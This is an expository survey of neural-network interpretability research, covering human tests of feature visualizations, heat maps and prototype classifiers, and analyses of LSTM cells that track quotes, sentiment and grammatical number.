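Feature visualizations are supposed to be good at separating the feature that drives a unit from whatever usually appears with it. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain the rest of the face too, whereas an image generated from noise needs to contain only what drives the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

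Fifty online workers did the task in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with feature visualizations. The visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, all of which gave 66–67% accuracy.

The participants who averaged 60% were also using some knowledge, though not of the unit. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose covered area varied less in colour and brightness. People shown feature visualizations therefore did only about four percentage points better than either rule, and neither rule uses any information about the unit. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. One unit with an apparently yellow-and-black pattern was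 easy, but accuracy was close to chance for many units and clearly below chance for one. The task was usually easier when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. Some of the difficulty came from using squares of a fixed size, which can't exactly cover a feature such as an ear.

Other ways of generating the images may work better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a closely related experiment that tested a newer method, MACO, with 174 online participants. Both the visualization method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another method and reports a study in which 58 people described generated images in a word or short phrase. The median similarity score of their descriptions was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL's images than for MACO's. VITAL's images were therefore easier to name, but someone who names an image correctly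 may still be unable to predict how the unit's activity will change when part of the input, such as half of a dog, is covered.

### Larger and newer networks

Networks built after InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, could plausibly be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to use one unit for several things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with more than 1,900 online workers, for 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

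With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Differences between networks were small and mostly not significant, though people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on InceptionV1, and more accurate classifiers were no easier to interpret. Feature visualizations again helped less than photographs for every network on which they were tested.

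The 80% accuracy overstates people's understanding. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested both versions of ResNet-50 after replacing the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. Units that were easy to interpret with the most extreme test photographs often became hard to interpret with the less extreme ones.

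The distribution of activity had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong responses. This suggests that a unit's strongest responses didn't come from a separate mechanism. If they had, it might have been unfair to test people on moderate responses. The drop also fits the earlier result that a "horse" unit's best label changed to "brown" once its moderate values were included.

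*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gave people the harder task of predicting where in a new image a feature would be active, and also asked them to describe what each feature represented. The study tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, rather than the networks' own units, and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for general use, had less readable features than transformers of the same size trained on labelled images. Readability didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark the study examined. Both studies found no tendency for readability to improve with capability, although one tested mostly convolutional units and the other tested autoencoder features in transformers.

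### Visualizations that don't match normal behaviour

Part of the weakness of feature visualizations may lie in the images themselves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. Suppose that F is an existing unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and combined the three in a circuit that amounts to

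```
B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualizes unit A will see doughnuts, although with photographs it responds to feathers. The classifier has an easy job because the procedure starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph.

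Such circuits rearranged all the visualizations in InceptionV1's last layer while changing its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy. It added filters that stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the much higher values that feature visualization reaches. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor.

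Nobody had tampered with the networks in the earlier human studies, so these constructions don't explain their results. Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activity caused by a generated "cat" was about as similar to that caused by photographs of cats as the activity caused by photographs of other things was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The generated image and the photographs lead to the same class largely through different units. This check covered one visualization method and units in the final layer, so visualizations of early units might do better.

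Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an image with the highest activity can't in general reveal how a unit responds to other images. A made-up example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why:

```
unit 1 = 0.9·(left pixel) + 0.1·(right pixel)
unit 2 = 0.1·(left pixel) + 0.9·(right pixel)
```

Both units have their maximum, 1, when both pixels are white, and their minimum, 0, when both are black, so their feature visualizations are identical. But if only the left pixel is white, unit 1 has the value 0.9 and unit 2 has 0.1. So even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the extremes don't show whether another image will give a high or a low value. The same holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. Guaranteeing a correct prediction requires strong extra knowledge about the unit, for example that its value depends linearly on a single input.

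The theorem rules out a guarantee, but trained units may still be more predictable than the worst case, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment is well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate the real images too.

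### ProtoPNet: classification by resemblance

Some networks compare an image with real images as part of classifying it. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. They intended it to reason roughly the way an ornithologist would explain an identification. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of identifying a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-colored sparrows in the training set.

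The network begins with ordinary convolutional layers. In the version that *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, they turn a photograph of 224×224 pixels into a grid of 7×7 positions with a vector z at each. A prototype p is a vector of the same length. The network then computes

```
d_j = min over positions of ‖z − p_j‖²      distance to prototype j
s_j = a score that rises as d_j falls       similarity to prototype j
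S_k = Σ_j w_kj · s_j                        score of class k
```

If a prototype is (0.9, 0.2), a position with the vector (0.8, 0.4) is at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one with (0.1, 0.9) is at 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, so the first position is the better match. Training also moves each prototype onto the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so that the user can be shown a real patch.

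The class score is therefore exactly a weighted sum of similarities to known training patches. But the similarities are between vectors, and the architecture doesn't ensure that two patches with similar vectors look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that carefully designed noise or JPEG compression artefacts can distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. A user who sees a bird's head matched to something that isn't a head learns that the two vectors are close, but not why. ProtoPNet also shares the problem with enlarged heat maps, because a position in the 7×7 grid can depend on far more of the photograph than the displayed patch.

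### Judging a classifier by its explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, Grad-CAM, BagNet and ProtoTree on people. ProtoTree is a network that compares a photograph with a series of prototypes along the branches of a decision tree. Each of the 19 studies had 50 online workers. Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, which few people can identify, and left out the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

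There were three tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing gives 25%. In the output task, they chose the class that the network had predicted. The results for birds were:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
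|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Chose the network's class, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
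| Chose the network's class, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

People believed more than half of the network's wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Grad-CAM did best when the network was right, but its heat maps barely helped people find the correct species when the network was wrong. On ImageNet images of everyday objects, people who saw no class names identified the network's answer from Grad-CAM's maps 48.0% of the time when the answer was right and 35.6% when it was wrong.

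BagNet's results are the most surprising because its heat map for a class averages exactly to the class score, so a person shown the four maps could predict the network's output by finding the map with the most evidence. Participants chose correctly in half the cases when the network was right and in 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people. Printing the averages beneath the maps would bring accuracy to 100%, but participants would then only be reading off the output.

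Kim and colleagues also measured the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had described. People's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, and the correlation for ProtoPNet wasn't significant either. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results.

There are good objections to how the study presented the prototype networks. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species and shows similarity scores and weights for all of them, but Kim and colleagues left out most of these numbers after pilot studies. For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding the scores departs from how these networks classify, and that finely graded ratings from people are unreliable.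 The study therefore tested whether people find the matches convincing and useful, and gives less evidence about whether they could follow the full calculation. Showing it would be more faithful, but the pilot studies suggest that it would overwhelm most people.

A more recent study, *EPIC* (2025), had a better result for prototypes. It adds prototype explanations to existing image classifiers. Participants saw explanations for the two leading classes and distinguished between them more often than chance would predict, though choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among four.

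### Learning to predict a classifier

In HIVE, participants could see the explanations while they answered. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants first studied photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without any heat maps. Each of the three rounds had five photographs to study and seven to predict. Some participants saw no heat maps, and others saw maps of what attracts human attention, which contained no information about the network. The study had 1,150 participants across three pairs of classes. With two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

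The researchers trained the first network to tell huskies from wolves, using biased photographs so that it would rely on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Half of the photographs in the test were ones the network got wrong, so people could not predict its answers just by recognizing the animals. In the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people without heat maps. This is the clearest evidence that studying heat maps can help people predict a network's answers on new images.

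The second network separated two families of plants by their leaves. The best heat maps for this network were simple ones that show the gradient at each pixel. In the second round, people who saw them predicted the network's output with 88.7% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for people without heat maps. In the third round, the gap narrowed to 82.4% versus 78.6%.

The third network was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the photographs were again ones it got wrong. None of the six kinds of heat map helped. In the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 54.1% of the time and people without heat maps 58.8%, but the difference was not significant.

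Colin and colleagues think the heat maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a husky classifier's heat map covers the snow, the user can almost infer the rule from the location. If a fox classifier's map covers the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier used their shape, size or colour. To check this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heat maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and the foxes' regions were very similar. This evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. BagNet's patch scores have the same limitation as the heat maps, since they locate the evidence without identifying it.

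Heat maps that scored better on the deletion test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and may even have been slightly less useful, so a good deletion score can't replace a test with people. HIVE similarly found no meaningful relationship between how well Grad-CAM's maps located objects and how people judged the maps.

Prototypes, which are examples of typical situations, may also help people anticipate errors in some settings. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two groups of 25 people on a program that drives a car in a racing game. Prototypes helped people foresee the program's failures better than no explanation did, but didn't make people more confident overall.

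### Experts with more time

Most of these participants were online workers who spent only a few minutes on a task. The HIVE studies lasted about 7 to 14 minutes on average, and Colin and colleagues showed their participants 15 training photographs. Engineers who work with one network for months might do much better, and so might bird experts.

The available evidence on predicting units gives this reply little support. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than other people at choosing between photographs. The two lead researchers who designed the experiment with covered squares also did the task themselves, and were only 1–6% more accurate than the online workers. However, they were looking at the same nine reference images. The work on InceptionV1's curve detectors shows that experts with better tools can predict a unit's responses, but it covered a few unusually regular units,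 not a whole network.

The reply is stronger for outputs, because none of these studies tested the people who would use the explanations at work. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would involve bird experts or other real users, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. An ornithologist might notice that ProtoPNet had matched a wing bar to a twig. Expertise could also make predictions worse, since someone who recognises the bird may predict the right species when the network chooses the wrong one. A fair test would have to include many of the network's errors, as the husky and fox experiments did.

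Experts may gain more from tools for finding faults than from trying to predict every output. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs to which the researchers had added misleading patches. They looked through its 1,509 prototypes, identified 27 that focused entirely on the patches, and built an interface that let users remove such prototypes. A person can spot a bad prototype without being able to calculate the class scores, although these faults were easier to recognise than most real ones would be, because the researchers had planted the patches and chosen a network that relied on them heavily.

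### Automated substitutes for human tests

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their own responses so that others could develop a program that predicts how readable a unit is to people. In their own first two attempts, they found that units whose activity was concentrated in one part of the map were not reliably easier to read, and neither were units that were active on few images.

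Much of the later work automates the explanation as well as the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which language models write descriptions of units or other parts of a network and check them. Researchers have applied the same approach to vision networks. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends it to neurons in the monkey visual system. Its programs propose descriptions and test them on simulations of the neurons.

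Programs that predict a unit's activity from a written description can examine far more units and images than volunteers can. They could also include the moderate responses on which people did badly. However, a program's accurate predictions show only that the description contains the necessary information, and a person may still be unable to apply it. For example, a program might predict a unit well from the description "brown, curved texture in the lower left, unless next to green", while most people could only guess. Anyone who uses an automated score to measure human understanding therefore has to check it against human answers, including answers about units that respond only moderately.

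## Single LSTM cells that track quotes, line length, sentiment and grammar

An LSTM cell holds one number at a time, so researchers study what it stores by running the network over a text and colouring each character by the cell's value at that point. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) used such pictures to look for cells whose values follow a recognisable feature of the text. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and of the Linux kernel's source code (6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers, with up to 512 cells per layer.

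### How a cell can track quotation marks

It is easy to choose gate values by hand that make a cell track quotations. The cell takes the value 1 at the opening mark, keeps it while the forget gate is at 1, and loses it at the closing mark:

```
character        a   “   N   o   ”   s
forget gate f    1   0   1   1   0   1
input gate i     0   1   0   0   0   0
candidate g      1   1   1   1   1   1
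cell state c     0   1   1   1   0   0
```

Plain text files often use the same character for both marks, so the gates also need to know whether a quotation is already open. They can find this out from the previous hidden state. Let q be 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let h be the cell's own previous hidden value. With the output gate open and the candidate fixed at 1, these made-up weights work:

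```
f = σ(10 − 20q)
i = σ(20q − 40h − 10)
```

Outside a quotation the hidden state h is about 0, so at an opening mark the input gate is σ(10), almost 1. Inside a quotation h is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so at the closing mark the input gate is σ(−20.5), almost 0. The forget gate erases the stored value at that mark, and nothing replaces it. Between the marks the forget gate is about 0.99995, so the cell still holds 99% of its value after 230 characters. With a forget gate of 0.99, it would hold only 10%.

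Training may not find suitable weights even though they exist. Karpathy and colleagues had a particular reason to doubt that it would, because their training gradients reached back only 100 characters and so couldn't directly connect a closing quotation mark to an opening mark further back. Nevertheless, they found a cell that stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. They suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then carry over to longer ones, which is plausible because the rule above doesn't depend on the quotation's length.

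Another cell tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and declining slowly with every character until the next newline. In the networks trained on Linux code, some cells turned on inside comments, strings or the parentheses after an "if", and one cell's value increased with the depth of indentation.

### What the pictures leave open

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and they describe those gates' cells as nearly perfect integrators, which add up new values and lose very little. No cell had a forget gate that was almost always nearly closed, which would have erased most of its stored value at almost every step. They could not explain why most gates in the first layer stayed between the two extremes.

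These statistics are weak evidence of long memory, because a forget gate that stayed at 0.9 would leave almost none of a value after 230 characters. The output gates are more useful for interpreting the pictures. None was almost always open or almost always closed, so how much of the coloured value reached the rest of the network varied from one character to the next.

The pictured cells are also chosen examples. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) credits Karpathy and colleagues with finding that about 10% of the cells were readable, but the 2015 paper gives no such figure. Labels based on a few passages can be wrong. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to respond to racing in general when researchers tested it in new contexts.

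Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that used only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting characters that depend on distant text, such as the newline, which occurs about every 70 characters in *War and Peace*. When a closing brace in the Linux code was within 20 characters of its opening brace, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage increased with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The network therefore used information from more than 20 characters back. However, the researchers did not remove any cells to see whether the predictions changed, so a group of less readable cells could have carried that information just as well as the cells pictured.

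Even someone who fully understood these cells could predict few characters from them. The best network for *War and Peace* gave the correct character a probability below one half for 42% of the test text. After Karpathy and colleagues set aside the errors they could attribute to short contexts, repeated words or rare words, errors right after a space, a quotation mark or a newline still made up 37% of the original total. At those points the network has to begin a new word, and knowing that a quotation is open rarely determines which word comes next.

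### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a cell that tracks sentiment. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels, only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character. They then ran other reviews, labelled for sentiment, through the network and trained a linear classifier on the final cell state.

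One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. Its final values on IMDB movie reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

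Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. With the unit at 1, the samples included "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, they were mostly complaints, though some included praise such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that the praise may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed samples but did not count how often the intervention worked. Still, changing the unit changed the sentiment of the output in the expected direction, and there is no evidence of this kind for the quote cell.

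Radford and colleagues call it an open question why one unit tracks sentiment so cleanly. One explanation they suggest is that an LSTM's gates act on each cell separately. To see why this might matter, suppose cell A holds 1, which the network should keep, and cell B holds 3, which it should erase. If the two cells stored A + B and A − B instead, they would hold 4 and −2, and erasing B would mean changing both to 1. A forget gate can shrink 4 to 1, but no value between 0 and 1 turns −2 into 1. The network could still add a correction through the input gate, so the gates make it convenient, but not necessary, to store A and B in separate cells. The rectifier in a convolutional network gives single channels a similar advantage over mixtures.

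### What the other units carry

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used Radford and colleagues' trained network to test whether sentiment information really is concentrated in one unit. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
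|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each set, using the Stanford data. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone. The comparison is uneven, since each classifier used 100 units rather than one, but it shows that a lot of information about sentiment lies outside the sentiment unit. The unit's 92.30% accuracy on IMDB reviews showed that it was nearly sufficient for classifying them, but not that it was necessary.

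However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. While the network processed a review, the unit's hidden value still fed into the gates of all the other units, which may have got some of their information about sentiment from it. To measure how much the network itself depends on the unit, someone would have to hold that value at zero while the network processes the review.

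They also tested the final state by adding one word to the end of every test text. Adding "Wonderful" to the short Stanford texts lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8% to 52.2%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words lowered it to 50.3%. A classifier that used the average of the cell states over the whole text was much more robust, reaching 89.1% on the Stanford data with "Wonderful" added.

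This test concerned all the units together, but its result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The label "whether the review is positive" would be misleading for such a unit, because its value might not be low at the end of a long complaint if the last sentence thanked the courier.

The same network design seems to produce a sentiment unit repeatedly. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version and again found one strongly predictive unit, though in theirs a high value meant negative sentiment. In transformers, the equivalent may be a direction, a fixed pattern across many dimensions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which suggest that many of its components pass on sentiment along one shared direction.

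### Two units for grammatical number

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM handles such sentences. The network had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, while the network was running, and repeated the test on 600 sentences of each kind.

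Two units, numbers 988 and 776, had exceptional effects. In the table, "small" means a loss of less than 10%:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | small | small |
| The boys greet | 100% | small | small |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | small |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | small | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | small | 78.3% |

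Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones, mainly when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. On a set of natural sentences from earlier research, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing the singular unit had no comparable effect, so average accuracy on ordinary text would not have revealed its role. Lakretz and colleagues report replicating their main findings in networks trained from other starting weights.

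The gates of the two units follow nearly the same schedule as those of the handmade quote cell. At the subject, the input gate opens and the forget gate clears the old value. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so "cars" can't overwrite the grammatical number of "boy". The output gate opens just before the verb. The singular unit stores a singular subject as a negative value and has negative weights to singular verb forms, so their product is positive and raises the score of "greets".

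Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that may control this schedule. They looked for units whose hidden values help predict how many grammatical phrases are still open at each word. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to its verb and drops right afterwards, even when a clause with its own verb comes in between. It has exceptionally positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative weights to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values and block input from new nouns.

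Removing the syntax units together lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size on most kinds of sentence with an intervening noun. But the only single units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance were 776 and 988, so something besides unit 1150 probably helps control their gates.

### A correct cell and a wrong answer

Removing either number unit hardly lowered accuracy on the easy sentences because other units also carry number. To find them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal values. The probe learned to tell singular from plural subjects from the activity of all the units except 776 and 988. It worked for a few words after the subject, but its predictions reversed at an intervening noun with the opposite number. These other units hold only the number of the latest noun.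 Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of them with strong links to the verb forms, and removing all ten did lower accuracy on the easy sentences.

The two kinds of unit can conflict. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the short-range units sometimes outweigh them, but left this for future work. Someone who read only units 776 and 988, however accurately, would therefore predict the correct verb nearly every time and fail to explain most of the network's errors in sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", where the intact network is wrong about one time in eight.

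### Searching for patterns across cells

To explain an output, we also need to understand the cells without an obvious meaning. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for exploring cells in groups. A user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds all the cells whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large body of text for other passages where many of the same cells are above the threshold at the same time.

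Strobelt and colleagues tried their tool on a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on newspaper text. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" without its last word returned other noun phrases of various lengths and with different first words, although the network had never received grammatical labels. Such matches are only hints, and the researchers say that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis. They therefore separately checked labelled phrases from the same collection, and found that the patterns of active cells largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

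Single cells with a clear meaning were rare in the networks trained on text and biological data, apart from cells for quotes, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some cells turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Quotations, code comments and chord progressions all have definite beginnings and ends, which suits a cell that can switch on, hold its value and switch off. If regular data make cells more readable, finding readable cells in a network trained on source code is weak evidence of how many there will be in a network trained on ordinary prose.

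### Probes for distributed information

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, object that inspecting cells one by one can't detect information spread over several of them. They studied a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state vector. The network had only 15 units and learned to work out sums written in words, such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))".

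There are at least two ways to do this from left to right. A recursive method works out each bracket separately, so after "three" it has −1 for the innermost bracket and keeps the 5 for later. A cumulative method keeps a running total and reverses signs where necessary, so its total there is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues calculated the value each method should have after every word, then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's state.

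Across 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals and 0.52 with the recursive values. Another probe predicted whether the network should currently add or subtract, with 98–100% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for those with nine. The network therefore seems to use something close to the cumulative method. The match is imperfect, because the probes did badly on expressions whose brackets cluster on the right, which should be easy with the cumulative method.

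Hupkes and colleagues first plotted all 15 cells. Two changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight in the final answer. It might have influenced the answer indirectly, through the other cells at later steps. Neither the plot nor a probe could show whether it did, because a probe shows that information is present in a state but not that the network uses it. Lakretz and colleagues combined a probe with ablation, which makes their findings more convincing.

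### Moving part of the work into a readable model

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tried to make the prediction depend less on the LSTM. They combined it with a hidden Markov model, which is in one of a fixed number of states at each step. One table gives the probability of each next state given the current one, and a second gives the probability of each character in each state. With ten states, the first table has only 100 entries, and a person can look through both tables.

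They trained the Markov model first, then fed its state probabilities into the output layer alongside the hidden state of a small LSTM. The score for each possible next character is therefore a sum of two parts, one from the Markov model and one from the LSTM, and the LSTM only has to learn what the Markov model misses. On the Linux code, the typical probability that each model gave to the correct next character (the geometric mean, worked out from their log-likelihoods) was:

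| LSTM units | LSTM alone | LSTM with a ten-state Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| 15 | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 15.3% | 15.4% |

The Markov model alone reached 6.3%. Adding it helped the smallest LSTM most and made almost no difference to the largest. All of these models are much weaker than Karpathy and colleagues' best LSTM for Linux code, whose reported loss corresponds to about 43% on a similar collection. The hybrid was also no better than an ordinary LSTM at detecting heartbeats in recordings from several patients, although Krakovna and Doshi-Velez hoped that more readable models would be useful in fields such as medicine.

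Krakovna and Doshi-Velez judged the readability of both parts of their model, the Markov model and the LSTM, by colouring text, as Karpathy and colleagues had done. They did not ask people to predict the model's output. Some of the Markov model's states separated comments and indentation from ordinary spaces, and another marked punctuation and brackets. They also trained decision trees to predict single LSTM dimensions from the preceding characters. When only ten dimensions were left, most tracked comment symbols, which they took as a sign that even this simple feature was distributed across the cells.

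## LSTM hidden states as evidence for particular words

Even if most LSTM cells have no obvious meaning, a classifier can be designed so that anyone can calculate how much each step of a sequence added to its answer. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, built such a classifier, NV-LSTM. An ordinary LSTM classifier computes its class scores from the last hidden state alone. NV-LSTM applies a rectifier to the hidden state of every step and feeds all of them to one linear layer:

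```
S_k = Σ_t v_kt · max(0, h_t)
```

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t, and v_kt holds the weights of class k for that step. The class score is exactly a sum with one term per step. Barberan and colleagues call a network explainable if a mathematical formula can account for its output, and interpretable if a person can understand it. NV-LSTM is explainable by construction, but they did not test with people whether it is interpretable.

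The design lost little accuracy. NV-LSTM did at least as well as an ordinary LSTM on all 20 time-series datasets tested, and on one of them it reached 74.7% while the LSTM reached 49.6%. On movie reviews, a version built from a GRU reached 90.1%, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary GRU.

Barberan and colleagues mostly judged a step's importance by its average weight, which can differ from its contribution to the score. A step with weights of 1 and −1 has an average weight of zero, but it can still add a lot to the score if the first weight multiplies a large value and the second a small one. On series with 24 steps, they set the steps with the highest weights to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 72.7% with one step removed and to 43.9% with five, then rose to 89.5% with ten. They attribute the recovery to the removal of steps with negative weights. The weights identified steps that mattered,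 but a simple ranking of the steps would not have predicted the recovery.

Fixed weights for each step are harder to justify for text, because the 37th word of a review may be "the" or "awful". Barberan and colleagues took the five reviews with the highest score for each class and listed the words at the ten positions with the highest weights. They found pronouns and prepositions, but also "dodgy" and "pointless" for the negative class and "happy" and "perfect" for the positive one. This is weak evidence, because very negative reviews probably have such words in many positions, and Barberan and colleagues did not compare these positions with ones that had low weights.

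### Exact for states, approximate for words

The larger problem is that a hidden state, like the cell state behind it, also depends on earlier words. Here are made-up contributions to the positive class for two short reviews:

```
the    film   was    not    good      total
0.1    0.2    0     −0.5   −1.6       −1.8

the    film   was    very   good      total
0.1    0.2    0      0.3    1.9        2.5
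```

Both sums are exact. The first three contributions are the same in both reviews because the LSTM has processed the same words up to that point. Changing "very" to "not" lowers the score by 4.3, but only 0.8 of this appears under the changed word and the other 3.5 appears under "good". Someone who coloured the first review by these numbers would conclude that the network treated "good" as strong criticism.

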